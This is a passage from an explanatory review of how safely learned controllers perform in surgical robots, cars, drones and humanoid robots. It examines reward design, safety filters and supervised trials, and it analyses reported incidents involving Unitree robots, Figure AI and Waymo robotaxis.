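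Even if it worked perfectly, a filter of this kind would protect only against the hazards its designers had described. The zones are fixed shapes in known places, and the filter checks only the position of the instrument's tip, so the shaft could pass through a zone while the tip stays outside it.

The researchers also ran the learned controller on a physical da Vinci Research Kit, with a no-go zone between the instrument and the object it had to pick up. The robot entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. The difference is convincing, though with so few trials the true failure rate with the filter could be as high as about one in four. In a test on a model lung, the filter also steered a cutting path around a protected region, but the commands came from the conventional path follower rather than the learned controller.

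### Learning to guide a cable

LS3 learns from experience where the robot can safely go, instead of relying on hand-drawn zones. It treats a state as safe if the robot has already completed the task from there. These states make up the *safe set*.

LS3 controls the robot using only camera images. One neural network compresses each image into 32 numbers, and others use these numbers to predict what will happen next, whether a state breaks a limit and whether it belongs to the safe set. LS3 uses these networks for model predictive control, and considers only action sequences that will probably end in the safe set and have a low predicted risk of breaking a limit on the way. Each success enlarges the safe set, so the robot can gradually explore further.

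Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on the research kit. The robot had to guide the end of a cable to a target without the cable or the arm touching an obstacle. This is harder than moving the arm alone because the rest of the cable bends and drags behind. They compared LS3 with a method that starts from demonstrations and penalises violations, and with the same method plus a recovery policy from Recovery RL.

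Across three training runs, the robot using LS3 soon did better than the demonstrations it started from. The other two methods failed to learn the task and caused more violations. Recovery RL had done well on a similar robot when the task was only to reach a point, so success on a simple surgical exercise is weak evidence of success on a harder one.

The safe set's contribution is clearer in the simulated tests, where the researchers also ran LS3 without it. When a two-jointed arm had to reach around an obstacle, the safe set reduced violations during training from 24.7% to 10.2% of attempts and raised successes from 73.6% to 87.0%. On a task with three blocks to push, violations fell only from 12.2% to 10.7%, but successes rose from 36.6% to 64.8%.

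The method that penalised violations had a violation rate of 3.3% on the block task, lower than LS3's. Wilcox and colleagues explain that it failed at the task so often that it spent less time near the dangerous states. A low violation rate can therefore mean that a robot is failing at its task.

In LS3, "safe" means that the robot will probably finish the task without breaking a stated limit. If the robot has previously succeeded by dragging the cable roughly across the table, the states from that attempt also enter the safe set. The method needs examples of violations before it starts and assumes that every attempt begins from nearly the same position. These conditions are easier to meet in a bench exercise than with a series of different patients.

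### Sharing the instrument with a surgeon

A surgeon and a learned controller can also control the same instrument together. In *haptic shared control*, the robot adds its force to the operator's, and the operator can feel the result through the handle. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) compared penalties with an explicit constraint in this setting in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*.

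The task was to move the tip of a simulated instrument along a straight line, around a solid obstacle and back to the line. Two of the methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO, deduct points when the robot comes too close to the obstacle. A short cut through the obstacle can therefore still score higher if it saves more points than the robot loses for the collision.

The third method, called the *epigraph* method, gives the policy a cost budget *z* and calculates

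max(predicted violation, predicted cost − *z*)

The violation is negative while the tip is at least half a millimetre from the obstacle and positive when it is closer. Training looks for the smallest budget that keeps this maximum at or below zero. If the short cut leads to a violation of +0.5, the maximum is at least +0.5, however many points the robot saves. The prediction also prioritises the worst moment ahead, whereas a standard CMDP adds up the cost over the whole episode.

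During training, a program replaced the surgeon. It was either a fixed rule that pulled the tip along the line like a spring, or a second policy that learned together with the robot's. The researchers trained policies with the learned partner and a spherical obstacle, then tested them with a cube in a slightly different place. With rMAPPO, the tip was inside the cube in 1.1% of steps. With the epigraph method, it never touched the cube but took a much wider detour. MADDPG also avoided collisions, mostly because the tip got stuck in front of the cube after about 60% of the route.

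Two people then replaced the program and controlled the simulated instrument with a handle. Each person made five attempts with each of six policies. The last column shows how often the operator's force and the robot's force opposed each other.

| Training method | Partner in training | Successes in ten | Steps in collision | Forces opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG (penalty) | Fixed rule | 10 | 1.9% | 59% |
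| MADDPG (penalty) | Learned | 9 | 0% | 90% |
| rMAPPO (penalty) | Fixed rule | 10 | 2.1% | 69% |
| rMAPPO (penalty) | Learned | 7 | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| Epigraph (constraint) | Fixed rule | 10 | 0% | 26% |
| Epigraph (constraint) | Learned | 10 | 0% | 94% |

The explicit constraint did best, with no collisions or failures in 20 attempts. The penalty policies trained with the fixed rule had also avoided every collision with the sphere in simulation with a simulated surgeon, but they collided when a person took the handle.

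All three policies trained with a learned partner pushed against the operator most of the time. They had probably adapted to a partner that pushed back in a way a person doesn't. This could be a hazard in itself during an operation, because if two opposing forces nearly cancel and one suddenly stops, the instrument will jump.

This was a small feasibility test. The two participants had also provided the data for tuning the handle, and the program estimated their force from the handle's movement because the device couldn't measure it. The forces were at most 0.04 newtons in each direction, about the weight of 4 grams. The instrument moved through empty space around a rigid object, so the results don't show what would happen if it pressed on tissue.

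### Force, blood and different bodies

The experiments on tissue retraction, no-go zones, cable guiding and shared control all define danger by position. Ultrasound scanning comes closer to a test of force, because the robot must press a probe against the skin firmly enough to get a clear image without hurting the patient. Qian and Ren describe a learned controller that receives force-sensor readings and earns reward for suitable downward force and low sideways force. Researchers tested it on a phantom, an artificial body part. According to the review, its images covered almost the same area of skin as those from another scanning method, but this result doesn't measure how often the controller pressed too hard.

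A phantom doesn't reproduce breathing, which moves a patient's kidney with every breath. Lifting one piece of tissue also shifts its neighbours. If a blood vessel moves 5 millimetres towards the instrument, a filter with a fixed no-go zone will still protect the vessel's old position. Pore and colleagues' workspace has the same weakness, because it depends on scans from before the operation. Hu, Guan and colleagues plan to have the robot find no-go zones from camera images, which would help with movement but make the filter depend on what the camera can see.

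Blood can cover both the target and the obstacle within seconds. This could completely change the images that a controller such as LS3 works from, even though the anatomy underneath stays the same. In the cable task, the cable, target and obstacle were brightly coloured, and nothing in the scene could hide them. A surgeon who sees bleeding stops the planned task and deals with it, but these policies were trained for a single task and have no such response.

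Bodies also differ in shape, stiffness and fat thickness. Qian and Ren report that a policy for moving an ultrasound probe to a standard view of the spine succeeded in 92% of attempts when the training and test images came from the same patients, but in only 46% when they came from different patients.

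## Trials of learned controllers in cars and aircraft

A driving reward of 1 point per kilometre and −100 points per crash favours a car that crashes once every 200 kilometres over one that stays parked. The first car gains 200 points for every 100 it loses, while the parked car scores zero. Staying parked scores better only if the car would crash more than once every 100 kilometres.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use this kind of break-even point to check published driving rewards. They compare three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway there, or never sets off. Then they find the probability of success, *p*, at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

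reward for staying parked = *p* × reward for arriving + (1 − *p*) × reward for crashing halfway

The distance per crash at that point is (*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × the length of the route. Here *p* / (1 − *p*) is the number of successful trips per crash, and 0.5 stands for the half-trip before the crash.

### Crash rates that driving rewards accept

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. For nine of the ten rewards, they could compare the score for crashing halfway with the score for staying parked. Crashing scored higher in seven of the nine, so under those rewards setting off is the better choice even if a crash is certain. The table shows two of these seven rewards and the two that passed this first check.

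| Simulated task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Distance per crash at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: driving always scores higher |
| Town driving (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None: driving always scores higher |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |

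The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre and deducts only 0.00002 points for total collision damage. CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but ten times a second it also adds points equal to the car's speed in kilometres per hour, so a car at 60 km/h regains those 100 points in a sixth of a second.

LeTS-Drive has the strictest reward of the nine, with a crash penalty that grows with the square of the speed. (The paper gives the penalty as −515.71, which leaves out the speed, but its break-even distance matches the full formula.) Even this reward favours driving with one crash per kilometre over not driving. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often.

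All of these rewards still score a successful trip above a crash, so training favours avoiding crashes when doing so loses little reward. The rewards fail when the road is too dangerous to drive on, such as in thick fog, and the right decision is not to go. A trained car may drive better or worse than the best policy for its reward. One of the seven rewards that failed was for a racing video game, so road standards don't apply to it.

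Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low, because a realistic penalty could teach an untrained car never to move, just as the robot hand learned to avoid touching anything. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty from a small value to its proper one as the driving improves.

They also found that all eight research groups that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in lane. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving over when that is the safest response to an erratic pedestrian.

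One way to choose the weights is to express everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to the passenger, the penalty for a crash that kills one person should equal the reward for 11.6 million kilometres of travel.

### Adding reinforcement learning to imitation

Human drivers rarely get into near-crashes, so recordings of their driving give an imitation-trained car few examples of how to handle one. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study led by the robotaxi company Waymo, combined imitation with reinforcement learning to fill this gap.

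The training program maximises the expected reward plus a bonus for choosing the actions that human drivers chose. The reward covers only safety. The car loses reward when it comes within a metre of another vehicle, and it loses more as the gap shrinks. At 0.4 metres, it loses 0.6 points. It is penalised similarly near the edge of the road. The car learns everything else, such as how fast to take a bend, from recordings of the human drivers.

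The researchers used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. A separate network ranked the segments by how likely a car using Waymo's planning software was to have a collision or near miss. The table shows the results for policies trained on the hardest 10%. A segment counts as a failure if the simulated car hits something or leaves the road. Route progress is the distance the car covers relative to the distance the human driver covered.

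| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Route progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods. Over all segments, it had slightly more failures, but the difference was within the variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning therefore helped where human examples were scarce but had no clear benefit elsewhere.

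The car trained with the combined method also covered less of its route, so it had fewer chances to hit something. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car got considerably further without a major loss of safety, but a large reward made the driving worse.

Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration, because the policy chose commands near the ends of the allowed range more often than people do. Seyde and colleagues saw the same tendency in simulated robots. In one scenario, the car slowed in an intersection and another car hit it from behind. Adding imitation brought the commands close to those of human drivers, although the researchers didn't measure jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

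They also sorted 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of imitation with simulator practice by cause:

| Cause | Combined | Imitation with practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped an object at the side | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light | 1 | 2 |
| Strayed into another lane | 7 | 0 |
| Another road user hit the car | 15 | 6 |

The last row is partly an artefact of the simulator. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, so they can't brake for the car when it departs from the human driver's recorded path. The simulator is a weaker explanation for the seven collisions that happened after the car strayed into another lane. The reward has no term for traffic rules, so the car has to learn them from the recordings, and it evidently didn't always do so.

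A failure rate of 2.81% per ten-second segment means about one failed segment in every six minutes of driving. Even if the simulator causes a third of these failures, the rest are far too many for a car without a supervisor. Lu and colleagues suggest that a rule-based backup could run alongside the policy, but they didn't test one.

### Learning in a real car

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put an untrained policy in control of a real car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy weighing 500 kg. The policy had to follow the lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. It received the image from one camera, the speed and the steering angle, and chose a steering angle and a target speed.

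The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver intervened, so the total reward corresponded to the distance the car drove before the intervention. The program had no map or definition of a lane, and had to learn which actions to avoid from the interventions alone.

During training, the program added slowly drifting noise to its commands. When the car left the lane and couldn't recover, the driver braked, steered or pressed the emergency stop, any of which disconnected the program. The driver then returned the car to the centre of the lane in about ten seconds, while the program spent about 25 seconds updating the policy. An episode also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h.

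The table shows the best result for each controller.

| Controller | Training | Interventions on the 250 m test |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 |
| Learned from camera images | 35 episodes, 299 m, 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 196 m, 15 minutes | 0 |

The last policy drove the whole 250-metre road without help after training on less than 200 metres of driving. This is strong evidence that a car can learn a simple task quickly, but very weak evidence of reliability. With no interventions in 250 metres, the true intervention rate could be as high as one every 83 metres, at the 95% confidence level.

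The training episodes for this policy averaged 18 metres, so the driver had to take over almost constantly. The low speed and the private road made that acceptable. At 10 km/h, a car has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, and the driver has more time to react. Even so, the researchers had to tune the noise partly for the driver's comfort. More varied noise lets the program try more actions, but makes the car's next move harder to anticipate.

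When other drivers wanted to use the road, the team stopped the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state, so the policy learned nothing from these encounters. Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that as the car improves, the driver intervenes less often, so the program gets less information about its remaining mistakes. These rare mistakes may be the most dangerous. The policy also receives no penalty for habits that the driver tolerates, such as passing close to a kerb.

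### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In dense traffic, when one driver brakes slightly too hard, the next brakes harder, and cars further back stop for no visible reason. These stop-and-go waves waste fuel. An automated car can dampen a wave by leaving a larger gap and slowing gently while the wave passes.

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tried this with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the cars drove in the morning rush hour for five days, and the team trained more than 150 drivers. The automation was level 2, so a driver had to supervise it constantly. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that it controlled only the car's speed and following distance, and the driver steered.

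The team tested both learned and conventional controllers that week. It had prepared two kinds of learned controller, one that sets the car's acceleration directly and one that works through its adaptive cruise control. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe a controller of the first kind that they developed for this highway.

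The policy receives the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, along with delayed data on traffic further ahead. It outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. Two fixed rules can then replace this output:

- The *failsafe* brakes at 3 metres per second squared if the time to collision is 6 seconds or less.
- The *gap-closing rule* accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared if the gap exceeds 120 metres or 6 seconds of travel, whichever is larger. The failsafe takes priority over it.

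The failsafe calculates the time to collision as

gap / (1.13 × own speed + 1 − speed of the car in front)

with the gap in metres and the speeds in metres per second. It deliberately overstates the car's own speed, so it enforces a gap even when both cars travel at the same speed. The table shows the gap at which it takes over.

| Own speed (m/s) | Speed of car in front (m/s) | Gap at which the failsafe brakes (m) |
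|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 20 | 90 |

The failsafe can't prevent collisions in every emergency, though Lichtlé and colleagues write that it prevents them. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 56 metres, so the car behind has 86 metres in which to stop. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car behind needs 150 metres. To avoid a collision, the driver or the car's emergency braking system has to brake harder.

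The reward has no term for collisions. It penalises the energy used by the car and the 24 simulated cars behind it, the square of the acceleration, long following times, and any gap outside the range that the two rules allow. The gap penalty is 0.6 points, more than three times the 0.18-point acceleration penalty for braking at full strength. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the rules, but preventing a crash still depends on the failsafe.

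The acceleration term discourages hard braking but not jerk, so going straight from full acceleration to full braking incurs no larger a penalty than building up to the same braking gradually. In training, however, the policy could change its action only once a second, which ruled out rapid switching.

In simulation, Lichtlé and colleagues found fuel savings of over 15% on stretches with many waves when 4% of the cars used the policy. The benefit depends heavily on the traffic. Jang and colleagues report that the deployed controller improved fuel economy by only about 3% in a simulated bottleneck. For the road test, brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars.

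A conventional controller can also smooth traffic. Jang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 21 people drove round a circular track and caused waves in the traffic. When one car switched to FollowerStopper, a controller with hand-written rules, fuel use fell by 20% to 40%. In a simulation of a California freeway, a learned policy saved more fuel than FollowerStopper in the conditions it had trained for. At other traffic speeds it matched FollowerStopper, and it did not need to be given the speed of traffic further ahead, as FollowerStopper did.

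These results concern fuel and traffic flow. To judge the policy's safety, an investigator would also need to know how often the failsafe took over, how often a driver braked, and what the policy was commanding at those moments.

### A drone that was faster but lost races

Swift is a racing drone with a learned controller, built at the University of Zurich. Racing is hard for such a drone because it has to fly at its physical limits while estimating its speed and position entirely from its own sensors (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*).

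According to the University of Zurich, Swift raced in June 2022 on a purpose-built track in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport. NEDO, a Japanese research agency, reports that the drones had to pass through seven square gates in order, in a space 25 metres on each side. The course included a half loop that ended in a full-speed dive.

Swift's fastest lap was half a second quicker than the best lap by a human pilot. But Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game* reports that it lost 10 of its 25 races. With so few races, its true rate of losing to these pilots could be anywhere from about 21% to 61%. A mission depends on how a controller performs on every attempt, which its fastest lap doesn't measure.

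A drone that loses a race by finishing second hasn't failed its mission in the usual sense, because it has completed the course and can fly again. One that hits a gate may be wrecked. When a drone inspects a bridge, finishing slightly late hardly matters, but a crash ends the job. An operator would therefore need a count of losses that separates slow finishes from crashes.

NEDO adds that the human pilots adapted better. Swift couldn't cope with conditions unlike those it had trained for, such as very bright lighting. The drone estimates its position from its own sensors, so bright light could make the estimate wrong, and the policy would then choose commands suited to the wrong position. Smoother commands or a better reward wouldn't prevent such a failure, and a safety filter that relied on the same estimate would fail at the same time.

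Motors overheated under the learned drone controller Neuroflight, a slower kind of failure that a short race might never reveal. Swift's races tested speed and precision over a few laps, not endurance.

A learned controller needs more safeguards in an aircraft with people on board than in a racing drone. The X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter in which the US Air Force has tested learned control, carries safety pilots who can take over. A safe landing is therefore evidence about the controller and the pilots together.

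### What supervision hides

Supervised trials can show that a policy works outside its simulator. Before the 100-car test, for example, the Interstate 24 team put learned controllers in four cars. Jang and colleagues report that when the team replayed those drives in simulation, the gap between simulation and reality was small. But such trials are usually too short to measure how often a policy would crash.

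Knox and colleagues' estimates imply that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old has about one police-reported crash every 2,000 kilometres. The researchers assumed that alcohol raises the risk 37-fold, so a sober driver of that age would have one roughly every 75,000 kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that a controller crashes less often than this sober teenager, a team would need to drive it about 225,000 kilometres without a crash. Even if all 100 cars had driven on all five mornings on Interstate 24, each would have had to cover 450 kilometres every morning, and some of that distance would have been under conventional controllers.

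Interventions happen more often than crashes, so a team can measure their rate sooner. California requires companies to report how far their test cars drive between disengagements, when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues recommend considering this figure together with distance per crash, because a cautious driver takes over more often, which makes the car look worse by the first measure, but also prevents crashes, which makes it look better by the second.

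A failsafe can make a poor policy look reliable. Suppose a policy drives dangerously close to the car in front once every 100 kilometres, and the failsafe corrects 99% of these errors. The car then crashes about once every 10,000 kilometres, so a trial of 1,000 kilometres will probably end without a crash. If the failsafe corrects only 90% of the errors on wet roads, a car with the same policy crashes ten times as often there.

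A team can detect this weakness by recording every override and the action the policy had proposed, then replaying those moments in a simulator with the safety layer switched off and counting how many end in a crash. The same method works for a human driver's interventions, as long as the simulated road users can react to what the car does.

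## Incident reports from robots and robotaxis in use

News reports of robot accidents usually describe the event and the injury well enough, but they often leave out which program or person chose the movement and how the source knows this.

### A kick in the nose

A video that circulated in February 2026 showed a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, losing its balance while performing for a crowd in China. According to Futurism, a man who appeared to be the operator tried to grab the robot before it tipped over. Once on the ground, it thrashed its limbs and hit him in the nose. The video later shows him squatting with a nosebleed.

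The explanation came from Eren Chen, who posted the footage on X on 18 February and claims to work for Booster Robotics, a competing manufacturer. He wrote that the robot was "trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall", and that it kicked the man while trying. He also mentioned a possible fracture. Futurism thinks he may be right, because G1s in other videos often thrash after falling. The article includes no reply from Unitree and no independent analysis, and Chen doesn't explain in the quoted post how he knows which policy the robot was running.

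The mechanism itself is plausible. In a made-up example, designers might train a policy to get up by giving it 1 point for every control step it spends upright, in ten-second episodes with fifty steps a second. A robot that gets up in one second earns 450 points, and one that takes three seconds earns 350. The policy will learn to get up carefully only if penalties for effort or sudden movements outweigh that 100-point difference. If the simulator contains no people, the policy is never penalized for kicking one. Unitree's actual reward may be much gentler.

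The operator's grip could have made things worse. If nobody held the simulated robot during training, the policy never learned what to do when an arm or leg is stuck. If the motor keeps pushing a blocked joint, the joint can swing suddenly when it comes free.

Unitree's G1 robots can get up with force. Unitree advertises the robot's "Instant Recovery" as "Rising to strike back". Hoai Anh and Ngo (2025), in *China's Unitree G1 becomes world's first humanoid robot to perform kip-up*, describe a G1 flipping from its back onto its feet. Futurism reports that another G1 tripped on a loose tile at a university laboratory in Shenzhen and jumped right back up. Davis (2025), in *Unitree Releases Kung-Fu Robots on the World*, writes that the G1's movements are based on deep reinforcement learning and training in simulation.

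However, a different learned policy could have produced the same thrashing. *KungfuBot* (Xie, 2025) describes policies that were trained to imitate highly dynamic movements and ran on a real G1. If a policy of this kind keeps following its recorded routine after a fall, the robot's legs go on kicking while it lies on the floor. Designers could fix that by ending the routine as soon as the robot detects a fall, whereas if Chen is right, they would have to change how the robot learns to get up.

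Unitree may not have trained the policy. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* describes how a student team trained its own walking policy for the G1's legs. Users also share policies online. Hugging Face's *SONIC Capoeira V8* offers one for a capoeira kick. It lists rewards for landing on both feet, limiting joint speed and ending upright, among other things, but none that concern people nearby. The policy passed all 112 of its simulator evaluations, but this is not evidence of what happens when someone stands within reach of the kick.

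A learned policy was probably involved in the February injury, given how people usually program G1s to perform. But this is an inference from other robots, and the only source for the claim about the get-up policy is one employee of a competitor.

### Other humanoid accidents

The causes of several other accidents are even less clear. The accounts come from the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), Mint, Khaama Press, and Landymore's *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (2026).

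| Date | Event | Harm | Reported control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A G1 kicked an engineer during a test | A kick, severity unclear | Imitation of a person's movements | OECD |
| March 2026 | A Unitree robot spun round and hit a boy at a show | A blow to the face | Not stated | Mint |
| August 2026 | A sprinting robot ran into a padded wall and fell | Sparks from its hip | Not stated | Landymore |
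| September 2026 | A robot kicked twice at an engineer | No injury | Remote control by the engineer | Khaama Press |
| October 2026 | Unitree's H2-X stumbled during a side flip | Part of a leg came off | Not stated | Mint |

In the December test, the robot may have worked as intended. Futurism describes what appears to be the same video, in which a G1 copies a man's martial arts moves and kicks him in the groin. If he kicked and the robot copied him accurately, the mistake was standing within its reach. The OECD's monitor classifies the event as an AI incident because the robot hit someone, regardless of which part of the system was at fault.

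The robot that hit the boy in March may have been following its choreography. It approached the audience while swinging its arms and struck him as it turned. A robot performing a fixed dance routine without any learning could do the same if it could not detect the child.

The August crash happened during practice for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. The robot was still running at full speed well past the finish line. It hit the wall, stumbled backwards and fell, and its hip gave off a shower of sparks. Landymore writes that several camera angles suggest the video is real, but that Futurism couldn't confirm it independently.

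Even if a learned policy moved the robot's legs, it may not have decided when to stop. An operator or a separate navigation program may have set the speed. A robot running at 10 metres per second needs about 17 metres to stop if it slows by 3 metres per second every second. If the command to slow down comes too late, the robot will hit the wall however well the policy controls its legs. The competition required fully autonomous runs that year, but the crash happened during practice, so a person could still have been involved.

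Landymore describes a second clip, also posted by Chen, in which a new Unitree robot failed to stop after the finish line and hit an electrical box. Chen works for a competitor and so has an obvious reason to share such videos, but they may still be accurate.

In September, an engineer was operating a robot by remote control while standing next to it when it kicked at him. He avoided the first kick, but the second knocked the remote control out of his hands. He picked it up and regained control of the robot. Khaama Press reports that neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause. The engineer may have pressed the wrong button, or the robot may have misread a command or carried out a planned kick at the wrong time.

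The H2-X's leg broke the day after the robot was unveiled. A bad landing could have snapped a sound leg, or the leg could already have been cracked. Unitree had just released footage of an H2-X kicking in a car door and jumping from a platform about four metres high, which means landing at nearly 9 metres per second. If the same robot performed the stunts and the demonstration, the earlier impacts might have weakened it. An engineer could check the broken surface for signs of fatigue, which would not be visible on video.

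### The allegations against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American robot company Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He claims it fired him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

*'Skull-Cracking Force'* (Kalil) summarises Gruendel's complaint. Gruendel alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee. Another robot allegedly came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. According to the complaint, the Figure 02 model produced forces in impact tests more than twenty times the human pain threshold, enough to fracture an adult's skull. Gruendel also accuses the company of dropping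 a certification for the emergency stop.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called his allegations "falsehoods". Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and the allegations come from a complaint rather than a court's finding.

If the impact measurements are accurate, the robot is strong enough to kill someone, whatever controls it, but the measurements don't show how likely it is to hit anyone. The refrigerator incident is closer to an unsafe action, but Kalil calls it a malfunction without identifying the controller. A software error, a faulty sensor or an operator's mistake could have caused the punch.

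### Why cutting the power may not make a humanoid safe

When someone presses the emergency stop on an industrial arm, brakes typically hold the joints in place. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall.

Take a robot 1.3 metres tall, about the height of a G1, and suppose it topples like a rigid pole. Its head reaches the floor at

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.3) = 6.2 metres per second

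A rigid robot that starts with a lean of five degrees takes about a second to fall. A real robot's knees and hips fold when they lose power, so it crumples and probably lands more slowly, but its whole weight still comes down. The contact calculation for a 10 kg arm gave a speed limit of 0.79 metres per second for hitting a free hand.

Whether to cut the power depends on the robot's posture. If the operator in the February video had cut it while he was holding the robot, the robot could have fallen on him. Once the robot was on the ground, cutting the power would have stopped the motors from driving the kicks, and the robot could not have fallen much further.

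A standing robot could instead lower itself into a crouch and then switch off, which engineers call a controlled stop. This requires working motors, sensors and software, and a fault in one of them may be why someone pressed the button. A learned policy that has lost control of the robot can't be relied on to lower it safely.

Designers could use a simple crouching routine that runs separately from the main policy, with a timer that cuts the power if the crouch takes too long. People would still have to keep their distance, because the crouch can fail. During tests, an overhead tether can catch the robot when the power goes off. If the stop button is on a handheld remote, the robot can kick the remote away, as the September demonstration suggests.

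ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as collisions and falls, and Sárosi found that the research was slow to take up key safety standards.

### What a recall reveals about a robotaxi

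A robotaxi has to recognise other road users, predict their movements and choose its own. Developers can train the software for each task differently or write some of it by hand. In a study for Waymo, Lu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning in a simulator, but their study doesn't show how the company trained the software in its taxis.

Official records are more useful than videos because companies have to describe the fault in them. In September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained this to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

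Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes classified the car as blocking a school bus and drove on to get out of the way. The features had not caused this problem before. Waymo corrected the priority and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

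A new prediction method and an older feature together caused the fault. The filing doesn't mention reinforcement learning. The new predictor may have been a neural network, but predicting what a bus will do is a different task from choosing the car's action. The evidence therefore doesn't support counting this as a failure of a learned controller.

Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the fault, and of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so it received roughly one citation every 1.2 million miles over those seven weeks. This rate understates how common the problem was, because most of those miles involved no school bus. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car drove on.

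### The wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, after the update, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The Waymo was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus and was the first vehicle to stop for it. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", although the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody crashed.

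The software had stopped the car correctly and moved off only after a person gave it a wrong answer, so it would be a mistake to blame a learned policy for the incident. Investigators can still ask why the software needed help to recognise the signals, and whether one reply should be enough to send a car past an extended stop arm. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

A later news article, International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), wrongly says the car stopped behind the bus. The NTSB reported, based on video, that the car was in the oncoming lanes.

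The same article reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. The investigation, recall query RQ26006, examines whether the 2025 update worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy and wants to identify their causes.

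That doesn't necessarily mean the original fault remained after the update. The January case also happened after the remedy, but its immediate cause was a person's answer. A count of cars that passed school buses combines failures with different causes, so NHTSA has to examine each one.

Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools close for the summer and a car can break school bus rules without being cited.

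### A child in Santa Monica

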